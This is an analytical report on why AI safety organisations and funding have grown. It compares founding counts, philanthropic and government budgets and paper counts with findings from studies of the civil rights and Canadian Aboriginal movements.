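# What drives the growth of AI safety organisations and of AI safety funding

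## What is to be explained, and what are signals and structural changes?

AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from the most capable systems. It includes technical research on making systems behave as people intend, tests of what they could do in the wrong hands, and work on the rules that should govern them. For most of its history the field was very small and depended on private donations. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, one of its first organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began in 2000 under another name to speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and turned to the dangers in 2005. Since about 2020 new organisations have appeared quickly, and governments have begun to pay for some of the work.

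That growth has three parts. The founding rate, which is the number of new organisations set up each year, has risen. Philanthropic funding, which comes from private donors and foundations, has also risen. Public funding, which governments provide for AI safety work inside or outside government, has gone from almost nothing to sizeable sums in some countries.

New organisations, philanthropic budgets and government budgets depend on different people's decisions, so they are unlikely to share a single cause. Starting an organisation takes a few people who want to do it and enough money for the first year. Philanthropic budgets depend on the judgement of a handful of donors. Government budgets depend on ministers or legislators, who weigh AI safety against every other claim on public money. The same event can therefore increase one and reduce another. A new government institute might persuade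 a donor that the state is handling the problem and private money should go elsewhere, or that officials will now listen and policy groups deserve more.

The distinction between signals and structural changes is modelled on Meyer and Minkoff's (2004) study of the American civil rights movement, *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*. They complain that researchers often use one set of causes to explain quite different outcomes. They cite Meyer's earlier work on antinuclear campaigners, who reached the widest audiences when government policy was most hostile and they were least likely to get the policies they wanted.

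### What counts as an AI safety organisation

An AI safety organisation is a body, or a distinct team within one, whose stated purpose includes reducing serious harm from advanced AI through research, evaluation, policy work or advocacy. The main kinds of actor around such work are these:

- Donors pay for it. The foundation Open Philanthropy became the field's main grantmaker after 2016.
- Research groups study the risks and possible remedies, at universities or at non-profits such as the Alignment Research Center.
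- Advocacy groups, such as the Future of Life Institute, press governments and the public to act.
- Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build the most capable systems and employ safety teams of their own.
- AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that evaluate advanced AI systems and study their risks, whatever their current names. (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute.)

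The count excludes donors unless they also do AI safety work themselves. The other boundaries are harder to draw, and some of them affect the dates as well as the total.

A safety team inside a company fits the definition, but its founding date is seldom public. If a count uses the company's founding year instead, DeepMind's team is dated to 2010, and growth after 2020 looks slower than it was. Departures also complicate the count. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano each led the safety team at OpenAI at some point, and after 2020 Amodei left to start Anthropic and Christiano left to start the Alignment Research Center. A count of organisations shows two foundings, although both founders were already in the field. It therefore helps to count staff as well, in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work or the equivalent in part-time work.

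University groups are harder to count. A professor who moves from general machine learning to safety adds a laboratory to the field without founding anything. Leaving such groups out understates the academic side of the field, but including them requires deciding when the professor's interests changed.

It is not always clear what counts as the founding of a government institute. Britain announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and then turned it into the AI Safety Institute. This could count as one founding or three. Singapore gave the role to an existing digital trust centre. Both cases come from *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), which identifies institutions of this general kind in seven jurisdictions. Only the British, American and Japanese ones clearly shared one model,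 that of a technical government body with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. The European Union's AI Office does similar work but is also a regulator.

A government institute is both a new organisation and an item of public spending. If the count of organisations includes such institutes, government action leads to foundings by definition. A fair test of whether governments encourage new organisations therefore has to count only those outside government.

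The measured size of AI safety depends most on whether the count includes the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which deals with present harms such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) gathered 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Counting all of these papers makes the field about 2.2 times as large as counting only those purely about safety. Papers are only a rough stand-in for organisations, and the sorting relied on hand-made keyword lists, so a different list would class some papers differently. Still, counts that include ethics are hardly comparable with counts that leave it out.

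The field of AI safety has no agreed boundary. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) contrast a broad conception, which includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, with a "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems. They observe that researchers often profess the broad view but work by the narrow one. They argue for adopting the broad view, partly because the field's boundary influences which experts policymakers consult and which research gets priority.

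That may well be right about what the field should include, but to explain why a particular set of organisations multiplied, one has to use the definition that founders and funders used in practice, which was mostly the narrow one. Campos and Schiff draw a similar line between the extreme-risk community and the ethics community, though they admit that it oversimplifies. Roytburg and Miller found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same community, so a grant programme or training course that reaches one community may never reach the other.

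A narrow definition of AI safety partly determines some findings. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of where research on racial harm gets classified, uses the narrow definition because it governs which risks trigger action under AI companies' own safety frameworks. The paper acknowledges that its finding that such research is classified under ethics is therefore partly true by construction. The same caution applies to any claim that "safety" grew while "ethics" did not. The definition used here is somewhat wider than the narrowest ones. It includes serious harm short of extinction, and an ethics body qualifies if its stated purpose covers serious harm from advanced AI.

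### Signals and structural changes

A signal is a visible event that shows attention or support from officials or prominent people but changes no rule, budget or office. A structural change is a lasting change in law, agencies, appropriations or access to decisions.

If signals drive foundings, then would-be founders watch politics for encouragement and act on what they notice, probably after a delay. If structural changes drive them, then people are always trying to start organisations, and new rules or new money determine how many succeed, whether or not anyone notices the change. Meyer and Minkoff sorted their evidence by how visible each development was to the people concerned and what practical effect it had apart from its message. Those two criteria give the following classification.

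| Example | Visibility | What it changes by itself | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter | High | Nothing | Signal |
| Legislative hearing | Often high | Nothing lasting; witnesses get a day's access | Signal |
| International declaration | High | Usually no law, office or budget | Signal |
| Executive order | High | Officials' duties, sometimes an office; no new money | Mixed |
| New agency | High at its launch | Staff, a mandate, a standing point of contact | Structural, and also a signal |
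| Appropriation | Usually low | Legal permission to spend | Structural; a sharp change can also be a signal |

An open letter is the clearest example of a signal. In 2023 Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio were among those who signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, but its publication did not itself change any law or budget. A hearing is almost as clear an example. It would become a structural change only if those invited gained a regular right to be consulted.

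The Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, warned of substantial risks from misuse of the most advanced AI and from loss of control over it. It set up no office and granted no money. But Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in the same month, and Araujo and colleagues note that other countries used this summit and the next one to share news of their own institutes. If a wave of new organisations followed, we could not tell from the timing alone whether their founders were responding to the declaration or to the institutes.

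An executive order, a written instruction from the US president to the executive branch, is part structural change and part signal. It can give agencies new duties and create an office, but it cannot supply the money. The Antideficiency Act forbids federal agencies to spend or commit funds before an appropriation, as Protect Democracy's *Using OMB's Apportionment Website Resources for Congress* explains. The new office must use money that Congress has already granted for a suitable purpose, or wait. A later president can also revoke the order, so the change may not last. It makes sense to count the duties and the office as structural for as long as they survive, and any unfunded ambitions as a signal.

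A new agency is mainly a structural change, but it is also a signal. It has staff, it may buy outside expertise, and it gives other groups someone in government to talk to. Its creation is also a signal to founders and donors that the government takes the subject seriously. Timing can help separate these effects. Organisations that appear after the announcement but before the agency has hired anyone or spent anything are more likely to be responding to the signal.

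Meyer and Minkoff treated the level of the civil rights budget as structure and its change from year to year as a signal, because they assumed that activists notice a rise or a cut more readily than a total. They counted having a Democratic president as both, and they acknowledged that any such classification is open to dispute.

### Promised, authorised and spent

Public money passes through stages, and a headline figure may come from any of them. An announcement is a promise of money. An appropriation makes money legally available. The Comparative Agendas Project's *Glossary of Budget Terms* describes it as a provision of law that sets funds aside for a specific purpose, for one or more fiscal years. In the United States, an appropriation is one form of budget authority. The Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress, defines budget authority in its *Glossary of Terms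 Used in the Federal Budget Process* (GAO, 2005) as legal authority to enter into obligations that will lead to outlays, immediately or later. An agency enters into an obligation when it commits itself to pay by signing a contract or hiring someone. An outlay is money spent.

A funding announcement by itself is a signal. It becomes a structural change once the money is appropriated, and funding can still be lost or delayed at each step.

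The early figures for AI safety institutes show how easily the stages are confused, and adding them up would produce a number with no clear meaning. Araujo and colleagues list £100 million for Britain "until 2030" and $10 million for the United States for 2024/2025, so the British sum covers a much longer period. Canada's C$50 million comes from a speech by the deputy prime minister in April 2024, and as of that October, when they wrote, there had been no further public news of the institute. Singapore's $37 million dates from 2022, before its centre became a safety institute, so it counts as AI safety money only in retrospect.

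### Political opportunity and the policy window

Signals and structural changes are both kinds of political opportunity. A political opportunity is any feature of the political setting, not necessarily formal or permanent, that makes people expect collective action to succeed or fail. This definition follows the political scientist Sidney Tarrow, whom Meyer and Minkoff quote. The concept is useful but dangerously broad, because one can nearly always look back and find something in the politics of a period that seems to have favoured a movement that grew. A political opportunity helps explain growth only if one could have identified it beforehand, or if it was present in some places and absent in others.

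Some openings, such as a change of governing party or an election year, alter the prospects of many causes at once. Others are specific to one issue, and an AI safety institute does little for housing campaigners. Meyer and Minkoff cite federal action against sex discrimination, which had no appreciable effect on the prospects of environmental or peace activists. If a general opening drove the growth in AI safety organisations, organisations in neighbouring causes should have multiplied too. If only AI safety organisations multiplied, the cause was probably specific to AI, and could be political or the technology itself.

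A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. The term comes from John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach governments. Because windows are short, they ought to favour organisations that already exist. A group with staff and a draft proposal can act immediately, while one founded in response may not be ready until attention has moved on.

The months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 look like a window. Campos and Schiff describe the pause letter, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google over AI risks, and a one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of the leading AI companies signed. In the same period, major funders, including Open Philanthropy, rapidly increased their grants for AI policy work. Because all of this happened at about the same time, a rise in the number of organisations founded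 in 2023 would fit almost any theory.

### The rival explanations

Signals and structural changes have to be tested against at least these alternatives:

- Private money: donors gave more, and organisations followed the grants. Foundings should then track philanthropic budgets whatever politicians do.
- AI progress: more capable systems convinced people that the risks were near, so growth should follow major advances even where politics stayed the same.
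- Incidents: visible failures and misuse alarmed founders, donors and officials.
- Trained people: courses and fellowships turned out researchers faster than existing organisations could hire them, and some started their own.
- Reverse causation: organisations produced the political opening that appears to have produced them. The extinction statement, for instance, came from the Center for AI Safety, itself an AI safety organisation.

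## How fast have AI safety organisations and budgets grown?

Any explanation of the growth has to fit its timing. The political attention of 2023, for instance, cannot explain why people founded organisations in 2021. The most detailed count with dates is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, posted in September 2025. It estimates that AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff, around 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 had been 400 in total.

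### Organisations and staff

McAleese searched for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI web research tool, and then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, also gave him data. McAleese recorded each organisation's founding year and estimated its current number of staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published research. He describes the final figures as intuitive guesses.

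The first version listed 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs and 45 non-technical ones with 489. After a reader noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, McAleese corrected the error and lowered the technical total to 629 FTEs. He also raised the non-technical total to 49 organisations and 500 FTEs. His tables don't match the organisation counts in the text. The technical table has 69 rows rather than 70, and the non-technical table still has 45 rather than 49.

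McAleese fitted exponential curves to data on technical AI safety organisations from 2010 to 2025. The number of organisations grew by 24 per cent a year and their full-time-equivalent staff by 21 per cent. At these rates, the number of organisations doubled about every 3.2 years and the number of staff about every 3.6 years.

Those are fifteen-year averages, and growth was faster after 2020. The technical table lists 13 organisations founded before 2020 and 61 active at the end of 2024. That is growth of about 36 per cent a year, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

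The 21 per cent figure for staff growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because McAleese assumed that every organisation had always had its 2025 headcount. For example, he counted 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010. The figure therefore reflects when organisations were founded, weighted by their 2025 size, but not how they grew afterwards. This method also overcounts staff in the early years, so the true growth was probably faster. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 recalled at most 30 researchers, and McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high.

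Another reader guessed that the rest of AI was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year. If that guess and the 21 per cent figure were both right, safety staff would have become a smaller share of the AI workforce even as their numbers doubled. I would not put much weight on that comparison, given the problem with the headcounts.

The growth rate for non-technical organisations is harder to interpret. McAleese gives it as about 30 per cent a year, but he also found that a straight line fitted their numbers well, and under linear growth the percentage rate falls every year. Growth from one organisation in 2010 to 49 in 2025 works out at 30 per cent a year when compounded, which may be where the figure comes from. Starting from two organisations instead would give 24 per cent. A doubling time calculated from this rate would therefore mean little.

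No later count seems to have the same scope. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated the number of safety staff at the AI companies and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight, but this estimate excludes people who work on safety elsewhere.

### New organisations by year

McAleese's tables give founding years, so they also show how quickly new organisations were founded. The last column below combines his two lists, counting each organisation once even if it appears in both, as Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety do. It does not count changes of direction, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's move into advocacy in 2024, as foundings. It also excludes government bodies, which removes the British and American AI safety institutes, the European AI Office and ARIA, a British agency that funds research.

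| Year | Technical list | Non-technical list | Combined, outside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019, yearly average | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 2020 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 16 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 14 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 | 23 |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Two Chinese bodies, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the China AI Safety and Development Association, may be close enough to the state to count as government. Excluding them would lower the 2024 and 2025 figures by one each.

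The founding rate in 2020 was no higher than in the years just before. It doubled in 2021 and rose again in 2022, and nearly all of that growth came from technical groups. The political attention of 2023 did not cause this first rise, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November 2022, and the open letters and summits came later.

Policy and advocacy groups follow a different pattern. The non-technical list has 2, 2, 4, 5 and 9 foundings for 2020 to 2024, excluding government bodies and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's change of direction. Most of the increase came after AI had become a political subject. That timing fits nearly all the rival explanations, but it is a reason to test technical and policy groups separately.

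The apparent dip in 2023 probably doesn't reflect a real slowdown. If foundings were independent events with a steady average of 15 a year, the yearly count would commonly vary by about four in either direction. The dip also depends on counting eleven technical entries since 2020 that carry the name of a professor or a university and may not be foundings at all. Six of the eleven date from 2022. Without all eleven, the combined series rises every year from 2020 to 2024, with counts of 3, 9, 10, 14 and 22.

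An organisation's founding date can also depend on what counts as its start. McAleese dates METR, which tests how capable AI systems are, to 2023, but it began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center.

A record number of groups were founded in 2024, but they have so far added fewer staff to the field than the groups founded in 2021. The 15 technical groups founded in 2024 had 83 FTEs in 2025, 44 of them at Goodfire and Transluce, while the nine groups founded in 2021 had 110. Part of that gap should close, because the newer groups have had less time to hire.

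### Missing entries, closures and recent years

Readers quickly pointed out omissions from the analysis, including three policy groups that McAleese had never come across (Good Ancestors, Pour Demain and the Centre for Future Generations) and, according to one reader, many Chinese research groups. The same reader, who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, estimated its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while the table lists 10. The table also overcounted in places. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence told McAleese that perhaps only a quarter of the centre's 25 listed FTEs did relevant work.

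The more general objection is that McAleese counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, which leaves out many academics who work on the same problems without the label. He accepted the point. The omission matters less for the founding rate than for the size of the field, because the founding rate depends on the number of new organisations, not the number of people.

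Three biases affect the trend itself, and they do not all push in the same direction.

First, closed organisations tend to disappear from the record. The technical table lists only three closures, all in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a research group at New York University, and the technical side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. There were very likely others in fifteen years. A web search in 2025 finds organisations with live websites, but it may well miss a small group that opened in 2021 and folded in 2023. Such omissions make the field look smaller in earlier years than it was.

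The absence of closed organisations from the list may exaggerate the rise, but it is very unlikely to account for all of it. If the founding rate had never changed, and one organisation in ten had closed each year and dropped off the list, the 2024 count would be about 1.5 times the 2020 count. The actual ratio is 4.6. To produce that ratio with a constant founding rate, about a third of all organisations would have to close and drop off the list every year.

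Late discovery would bias the estimates in the opposite direction. If McAleese learned of people only some years after they had started, his count would miss the most people in the newest years and hide some of the recent growth. One reader noticed that his estimates for past years kept going up and, attributing this to late discovery, suggested that the true current number was 50 to 100 per cent higher. But McAleese pointed out that part of the revision came from his headcount assumption. In 2022 he had modelled each organisation as starting with one person and growing steadily, which gave much lower figures for early years. The reader's range is therefore probably too high.

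Finally, the data for 2025 are incomplete. A reader thought the curves were starting to flatten that year, and McAleese replied that it was only September.

The founding counts in a second dataset, which appeared in 2026, are essentially the same as McAleese's and so don't independently confirm them. The dataset contains 323 events in the history of AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, including 24 foundings in 2024, described as a record, and 7 in 2025. According to the notes on its method, its newly founded organisations come from an analysis of field growth on the Effective Altruism Forum, where McAleese posted his. All 22 of the new organisations from 2024 and 2025 named in the accompanying text are in his tables, which give 25 foundings for 2024 and 7 for 2025 when government bodies are included.

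This also means the drop from 24 to 7 is not evidence of a slump. The 2025 figure looks like McAleese's nine-month count carried over into a timeline that runs nine months longer. According to its compiler, the newer dataset also covers recent years more densely, because the search used current documents for recent events and retrospective accounts for older ones.

### Private and public money

The 2026 dataset also itemises about $764 million of grants in 79 entries. Of this, $415 million came from private donors, $339 million from governments and $9 million from a fund run by the AI companies' industry body. The compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023.

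Cumulative government funding overtook Open Philanthropy's itemised grants of $177 million, but not the total from private donors. The $177 million understates what Open Philanthropy gave, since the yearly totals in the same dataset add up to about $305 million.

The claim may hold for yearly amounts, but the dataset compares announced multi-year programmes with grants that donors awarded in a single year. Britain's £100 million was meant to last until 2030, Canada's C$50 million covers five years and Australia's A$29.9 million covers four. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaking body financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $42 million. Britain's announcement that year was worth about $125 million, more than the two donors' combined $88 million, but spread evenly to 2030 it comes to about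 $18 million a year. The compiler also puts the British institute's annual budget at around £50 million (about $63 million), which is still less than the two donors gave.

Some of the money under "government" is not purely governmental either. The British total appears to include about $34 million for the Alignment Project, a research fund at the AI Security Institute. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the fund pools money from backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. Another $5 million in an American research programme overlaps with a grant from Open Philanthropy.

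The private funding figures contain a smaller error. The dataset counts all $144 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave as AI safety money. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which classified the fund's 2025 recipients using their websites, found that about 86 per cent of that year's money went to AI. If that share is typical, the dataset overcounts by about $20 million.

A bigger problem is that the dataset leaves out a lot of private money. It has 79 entries covering two decades, whereas Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, lists 232 grants in 2025 from Coefficient Giving alone (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). The funders Manifund covers gave about $566 million in 2025, including $409 million from Coefficient Giving. Private donors therefore gave more that year than all the government programmes in the 2026 dataset combined. The claim could be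 true of 2025 only if governments spent much more than the dataset records.

| Total | Amount | What the figure contains |
|---|---|---|
| Private grants in the 2026 dataset, all years | $415 million | Selected grants, plus some funders' yearly totals |
| Government programmes in the 2026 dataset, all years | $339 million | Mostly announced budgets, often for several years |
| Private funders in 2025, from Manifund | About $566 million | Published totals and estimates, with some double counting |
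| Private funders in 2026, from Manifund | About $1.85 billion | Mostly plans and expectations |

Manifund's totals are rough as well. Some funders give to one another, so the same dollar can be counted twice. Coefficient's $409 million includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's own figure for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025 is $351 million.

The expected total for 2026 is more than three times the total for 2025, but it consists mostly of announcements. Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, not AI alone. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for another $250 million. In June it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. Funding can end up well above or below what was expected.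 The version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* on the Effective Altruism Forum forecast that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would give $20–40 million in 2026, and the fund then recommended about $63 million. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million when it opened in 2022, but the 2026 dataset includes only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from before its collapse that November.

A larger database of grants, also from Manifund, tracks about $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003. It is the most complete so far, but it fills gaps with estimates, which make up most of the total for some funders. Manifund notes that the database itemises only 9 per cent of the $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors.

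None of these sources gives a consistent yearly series for total philanthropic budgets. The longest series covers Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety, which rose from about $1 million in 2015 to $43 million in 2017, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI, and peaked at $82 million in 2021. For 2024, the grants database gives about $28 million, while Open Philanthropy reported about $50 million, and the sources for earlier years used other counting methods. Even on the higher figure, Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, spent less on technical safety in 2024 than in 2021, while the number of new technical organisations rose from 9 to 15. The itemised philanthropic figures therefore do not show funding and the number of new organisations rising together year by year, though other donors may have made up the difference.

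### Research papers

Counting papers gives a measure of the field's growth that doesn't depend on anyone's list of organisations. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three databases of academic work up to 2019 and found that research on safety in a broad sense had increased significantly since 2015, with explainable AI contributing the most. Their definition included fairness and privacy, so much of this growth was in subjects that the narrower definition of AI safety leaves out. There was hardly any work on AI policy before 2018.

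The best figures for the years since then come from the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A 2026 project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted there from 2019 onwards, based on their titles and abstracts. It counted 2,328 as AI safety papers, with separate categories for work on truthfulness, reliability and fairness.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
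|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold between 2019 and 2026. Because the conferences accepted more than four times as many papers overall in 2026 as in 2019, safety papers' share of the total is a better measure of growth. That share rose 25-fold, with the sharpest change between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. Since a paper takes months to write and review, work on many of the 2024 papers must have begun in 2023.

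Broader measures show slower growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that safety research grew by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023 but still made up only about 2 per cent of all AI research. That count includes only papers with an English title and abstract, so it misses work published only in Chinese. In the 2026 dataset, the number of preprints containing safety-related phrases, with each paper counted once, rises from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Part of that increase may come from researchers adopting the vocabulary. The sources' growth estimates differ, as expected given their different definitions, but all show a large increase.

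The conference figures leave out blog posts, reports, workshop papers and preprints, where a large part of safety work appears. Safety research is also hard to separate from ordinary efforts to make AI products work well. The largest categories are interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), with 657 papers, and training models to behave as intended, with 457, and AI companies have commercial reasons to want both. By contrast, only nine papers were about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators.

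The same project searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations and their funders. In 2019 it found links in five of the nine papers. In 2026 it found them in 150 of the 954 papers whose text it could retrieve, or about 16 per cent. It probably missed about a tenth of the links, which would change these shares only slightly. Safety organisations and their funders were linked to more papers each year, but most of the growth in research came from people with no visible connection to them. The reasons organisations multiplied may therefore explain little of the growth in research.

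## What do studies of earlier movements say about signals and structural changes?

AI safety has grown rapidly for only about five years, and most of the possible causes occurred at the same time. Older movements have longer records. The most useful record covers the American civil rights movement from 1955 to 1985, because Meyer and Minkoff used it to test signals and structural changes in separate statistical models and against several outcomes.

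### The civil rights study

For each year, Meyer and Minkoff recorded:

- Protest: the number of events that the movement itself started, including disorderly ones but leaving out lobbying and election campaigns. The yearly average was 43 and the maximum 240.
- Foundings: the number of new national membership organisations that promoted black civil rights through protest or advocacy. The average was three a year and the maximum 13.
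- Policy: annual federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights, in 1982 dollars. Funding began in 1957, averaged $7.8 million a year over the whole period and peaked at about $16 million.

The Commission could investigate and report but could not enforce the law, so its budget is more like an AI safety institute's than most social spending is.

Protest was highest between 1961 and 1965, and foundings peaked somewhat later. The Commission's budget grew substantially between 1970 and 1978, when protest and foundings were both declining.

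The structural model assumes that people are always trying to organise, so it compares each outcome with conditions in the same year. The conditions specific to civil rights are whether the year came after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the share of eligible black Americans registered to vote, the Commission's budget, and the amount of protest. The general political conditions are the size of the Democratic majority in the House of Representatives, turnover in Congress, the number of very close congressional races, whether it was a presidential election year, and whether the president was a Democrat.

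Meyer and Minkoff assumed that signals take effect after a delay, so nearly all the conditions in their signal model are from the year before the outcome. They include the percentage change in the Commission's budget, the number of black members of Congress, Supreme Court rulings in favour of black civil rights, *New York Times* coverage of the movement's activities other than protest, and the amount of protest. The exception is a favourable mention of civil rights in the State of the Union address, the president's annual speech to Congress. Presidents give the speech in January, so Meyer and Minkoff compared these mentions with outcomes in the same year. The model also includes the Democratic majority, close races and whether the president was a Democrat.

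They modelled foundings with Poisson regression, a method for small counts that estimates how one condition multiplies the expected number of foundings while the other conditions stay the same. They modelled protest, which ranged from 2 to 240 events a year, with negative binomial regression, a variant that allows for wider variation. In both methods, a coefficient of *b* means that one more unit of the condition multiplies the expected count by *e* to the power *b*. For example, the coefficient of 0.569 for a Democratic president in the protest model means that about 76 per cent more protest events are expected under a Democratic president. They modelled the Commission's budget with a time-series regression, which allows for the fact that each year's budget tends to resemble those of the two years before.

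With all the conditions included, these had statistically significant effects:

| Outcome | Structural model | Signal model |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | More under Democratic presidents; less when the Commission's budget was larger | More with a larger Democratic majority; less with more black members of Congress |
| New organisations | More under Democratic presidents and in presidential election years; weaker evidence of more with higher voter registration | More after media attention and under Democratic presidents; fewer after budget gains, protest and close congressional races, and when the president gave civil rights attention |
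| Commission's budget | Higher after the mid-1960s laws, under Democratic presidents and with more protest | No effects |

Meyer and Minkoff concluded that foundings depend most on signals, while structural conditions determine policy outcomes such as the Commission's budget. Some of the estimated effects are large. After the mid-1960s laws, the budget was about $2.4 million a year higher than the model would otherwise predict, and under a Democratic president it was about $1.2 million higher. Fifty more protest events in one year went with about 37 per cent fewer foundings in the next.

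The two clearest structural effects on foundings, a Democratic president and a presidential election, were general openings, not ones specific to civil rights.

### Why presidential attention might discourage founding

Activists founded fewer organisations in years when the president spoke favourably about civil rights. This is surprising, because Meyer and Minkoff had included presidential attention as a signal that might encourage activists to mobilise. Activists also protested more in those years, but this effect appears only in a smaller version of the signal model that omits general political conditions.

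Meyer and Minkoff suggest that activists saw a chance to change policy, used the groups they already had to press for results, and put off building new ones, which is slow and expensive.

They offer this only as a hypothesis, and it is plausible. But presidents mentioned civil rights favourably in about half of the 31 years, so a mention hardly marks a rare or brief opening. Another explanation is that people see less need for a new group once the president has taken up their cause, which would also fit the fall in foundings after budget gains. The increase in protest fits the policy window better, since satisfied activists would presumably protest less, but that increase is the less well supported part of the result.

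If the policy window explanation is right, foundings might recover a year or two later, once the attention has passed. The model can't be used to test for such a recovery, because it relates the speech only to foundings in the same year.

### How much weight the study can bear

The study has only 31 yearly observations, covering about 93 foundings, but each founding model has nine explanatory variables. Some of those variables contain very little information. Democrats held the presidency in two stretches, from 1961 to 1968 and from 1977 to 1980, so anything else that distinguished those years could produce the same result. The variable for the mid-1960s laws only compares the years before them with the years after.

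Chance alone is still unlikely to explain the founding results. If none of the nine variables in the signal model mattered, fewer than one would look significant by chance on average, but Meyer and Minkoff report six. But the variables overlap. Media coverage and protest had a correlation of 0.66, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect step. By itself, protest had almost no correlation with foundings in the following year (0.02). Its negative effect appears only when the model holds media coverage and the other conditions constant, so the estimate depends heavily on the few years in which coverage and protest diverged. The effect may be real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the estimate suggests.

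How the measures are classified also matters. Meyer and Minkoff acknowledge that voter registration could count as an outcome of the movement rather than a condition for it, and that the number of black members of Congress could count as a gain already won rather than a sign of openness.

The difference in timing is a more serious problem for the contrast between signals and structures. Protest and a Democratic president appear in both models, and each was associated with a higher Commission budget in the same year but not in the following year. So for two of the three conditions associated with higher budgets, the models differ only in timing. The evidence that structural changes matter more than signals for budgets rests on the mid-1960s laws and the lack of any detectable effect from the other signals. The State of the Union variable has no lag and also had no effect on the budget, but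 a speech in January comes too late to change most of that year's spending.

Same-year figures also cannot show whether protest changed the Commission's budget or the budget changed protest. In the protest model, years with a larger budget had less protest, while in the budget model, years with more protest had a larger budget. These findings could both be true, because the budget model adjusts for the previous two years' spending and so picks up departures from the recent trend, whereas the protest model uses the level of the budget.

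The signal model fit the data on foundings better than the structural model did, with the same number of variables. The lag may have left the signal model with one less year of data, which would make its fit look better than it was. Neither model includes private donations or the number of civil rights organisations that already existed, and either could have affected how many new ones were founded.

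### Public money in Canada and votes for women

Ramos (2008), in *Opportunity for Whom?*, objected that Meyer and Minkoff had lagged the signals but not the structural conditions. He argued that establishing a cause requires showing that it came before its effect. Ramos put structural conditions, signals and general politics into a single model of Aboriginal mobilisation in Canada from 1951 to 2000. He ran the model with same-year conditions, with the previous year's conditions, and with year-to-year changes in conditions.

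Ramos found 510 new organisations in official notices of incorporation. Of these, 268 provided services such as employment training, 125 were associations or clubs, and 112 were political. A larger budget for the federal department for Indian affairs was the only condition that went with more foundings of every type, both in the same year and a year later. Of the signals, Supreme Court decisions had no detectable effect on foundings, and newspaper coverage never increased them. More coverage went with fewer new political organisations a year later. These coverage results don't directly contradict Meyer and Minkoff's, because they counted mentions, while Ramos measured the average length of articles.

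The effect of public money is also the opposite of what Meyer and Minkoff found. In their signal model, increases in the Commission on Civil Rights' budget were associated with fewer new organisations. The most likely reason for the difference is that the Canadian department gave some of its budget to Aboriginal organisations and communities, whereas the Commission existed mainly to do its own work. If the same difference applies to AI safety, a government that expands its own institute may affect outside organisations quite differently from one that hands out grants.

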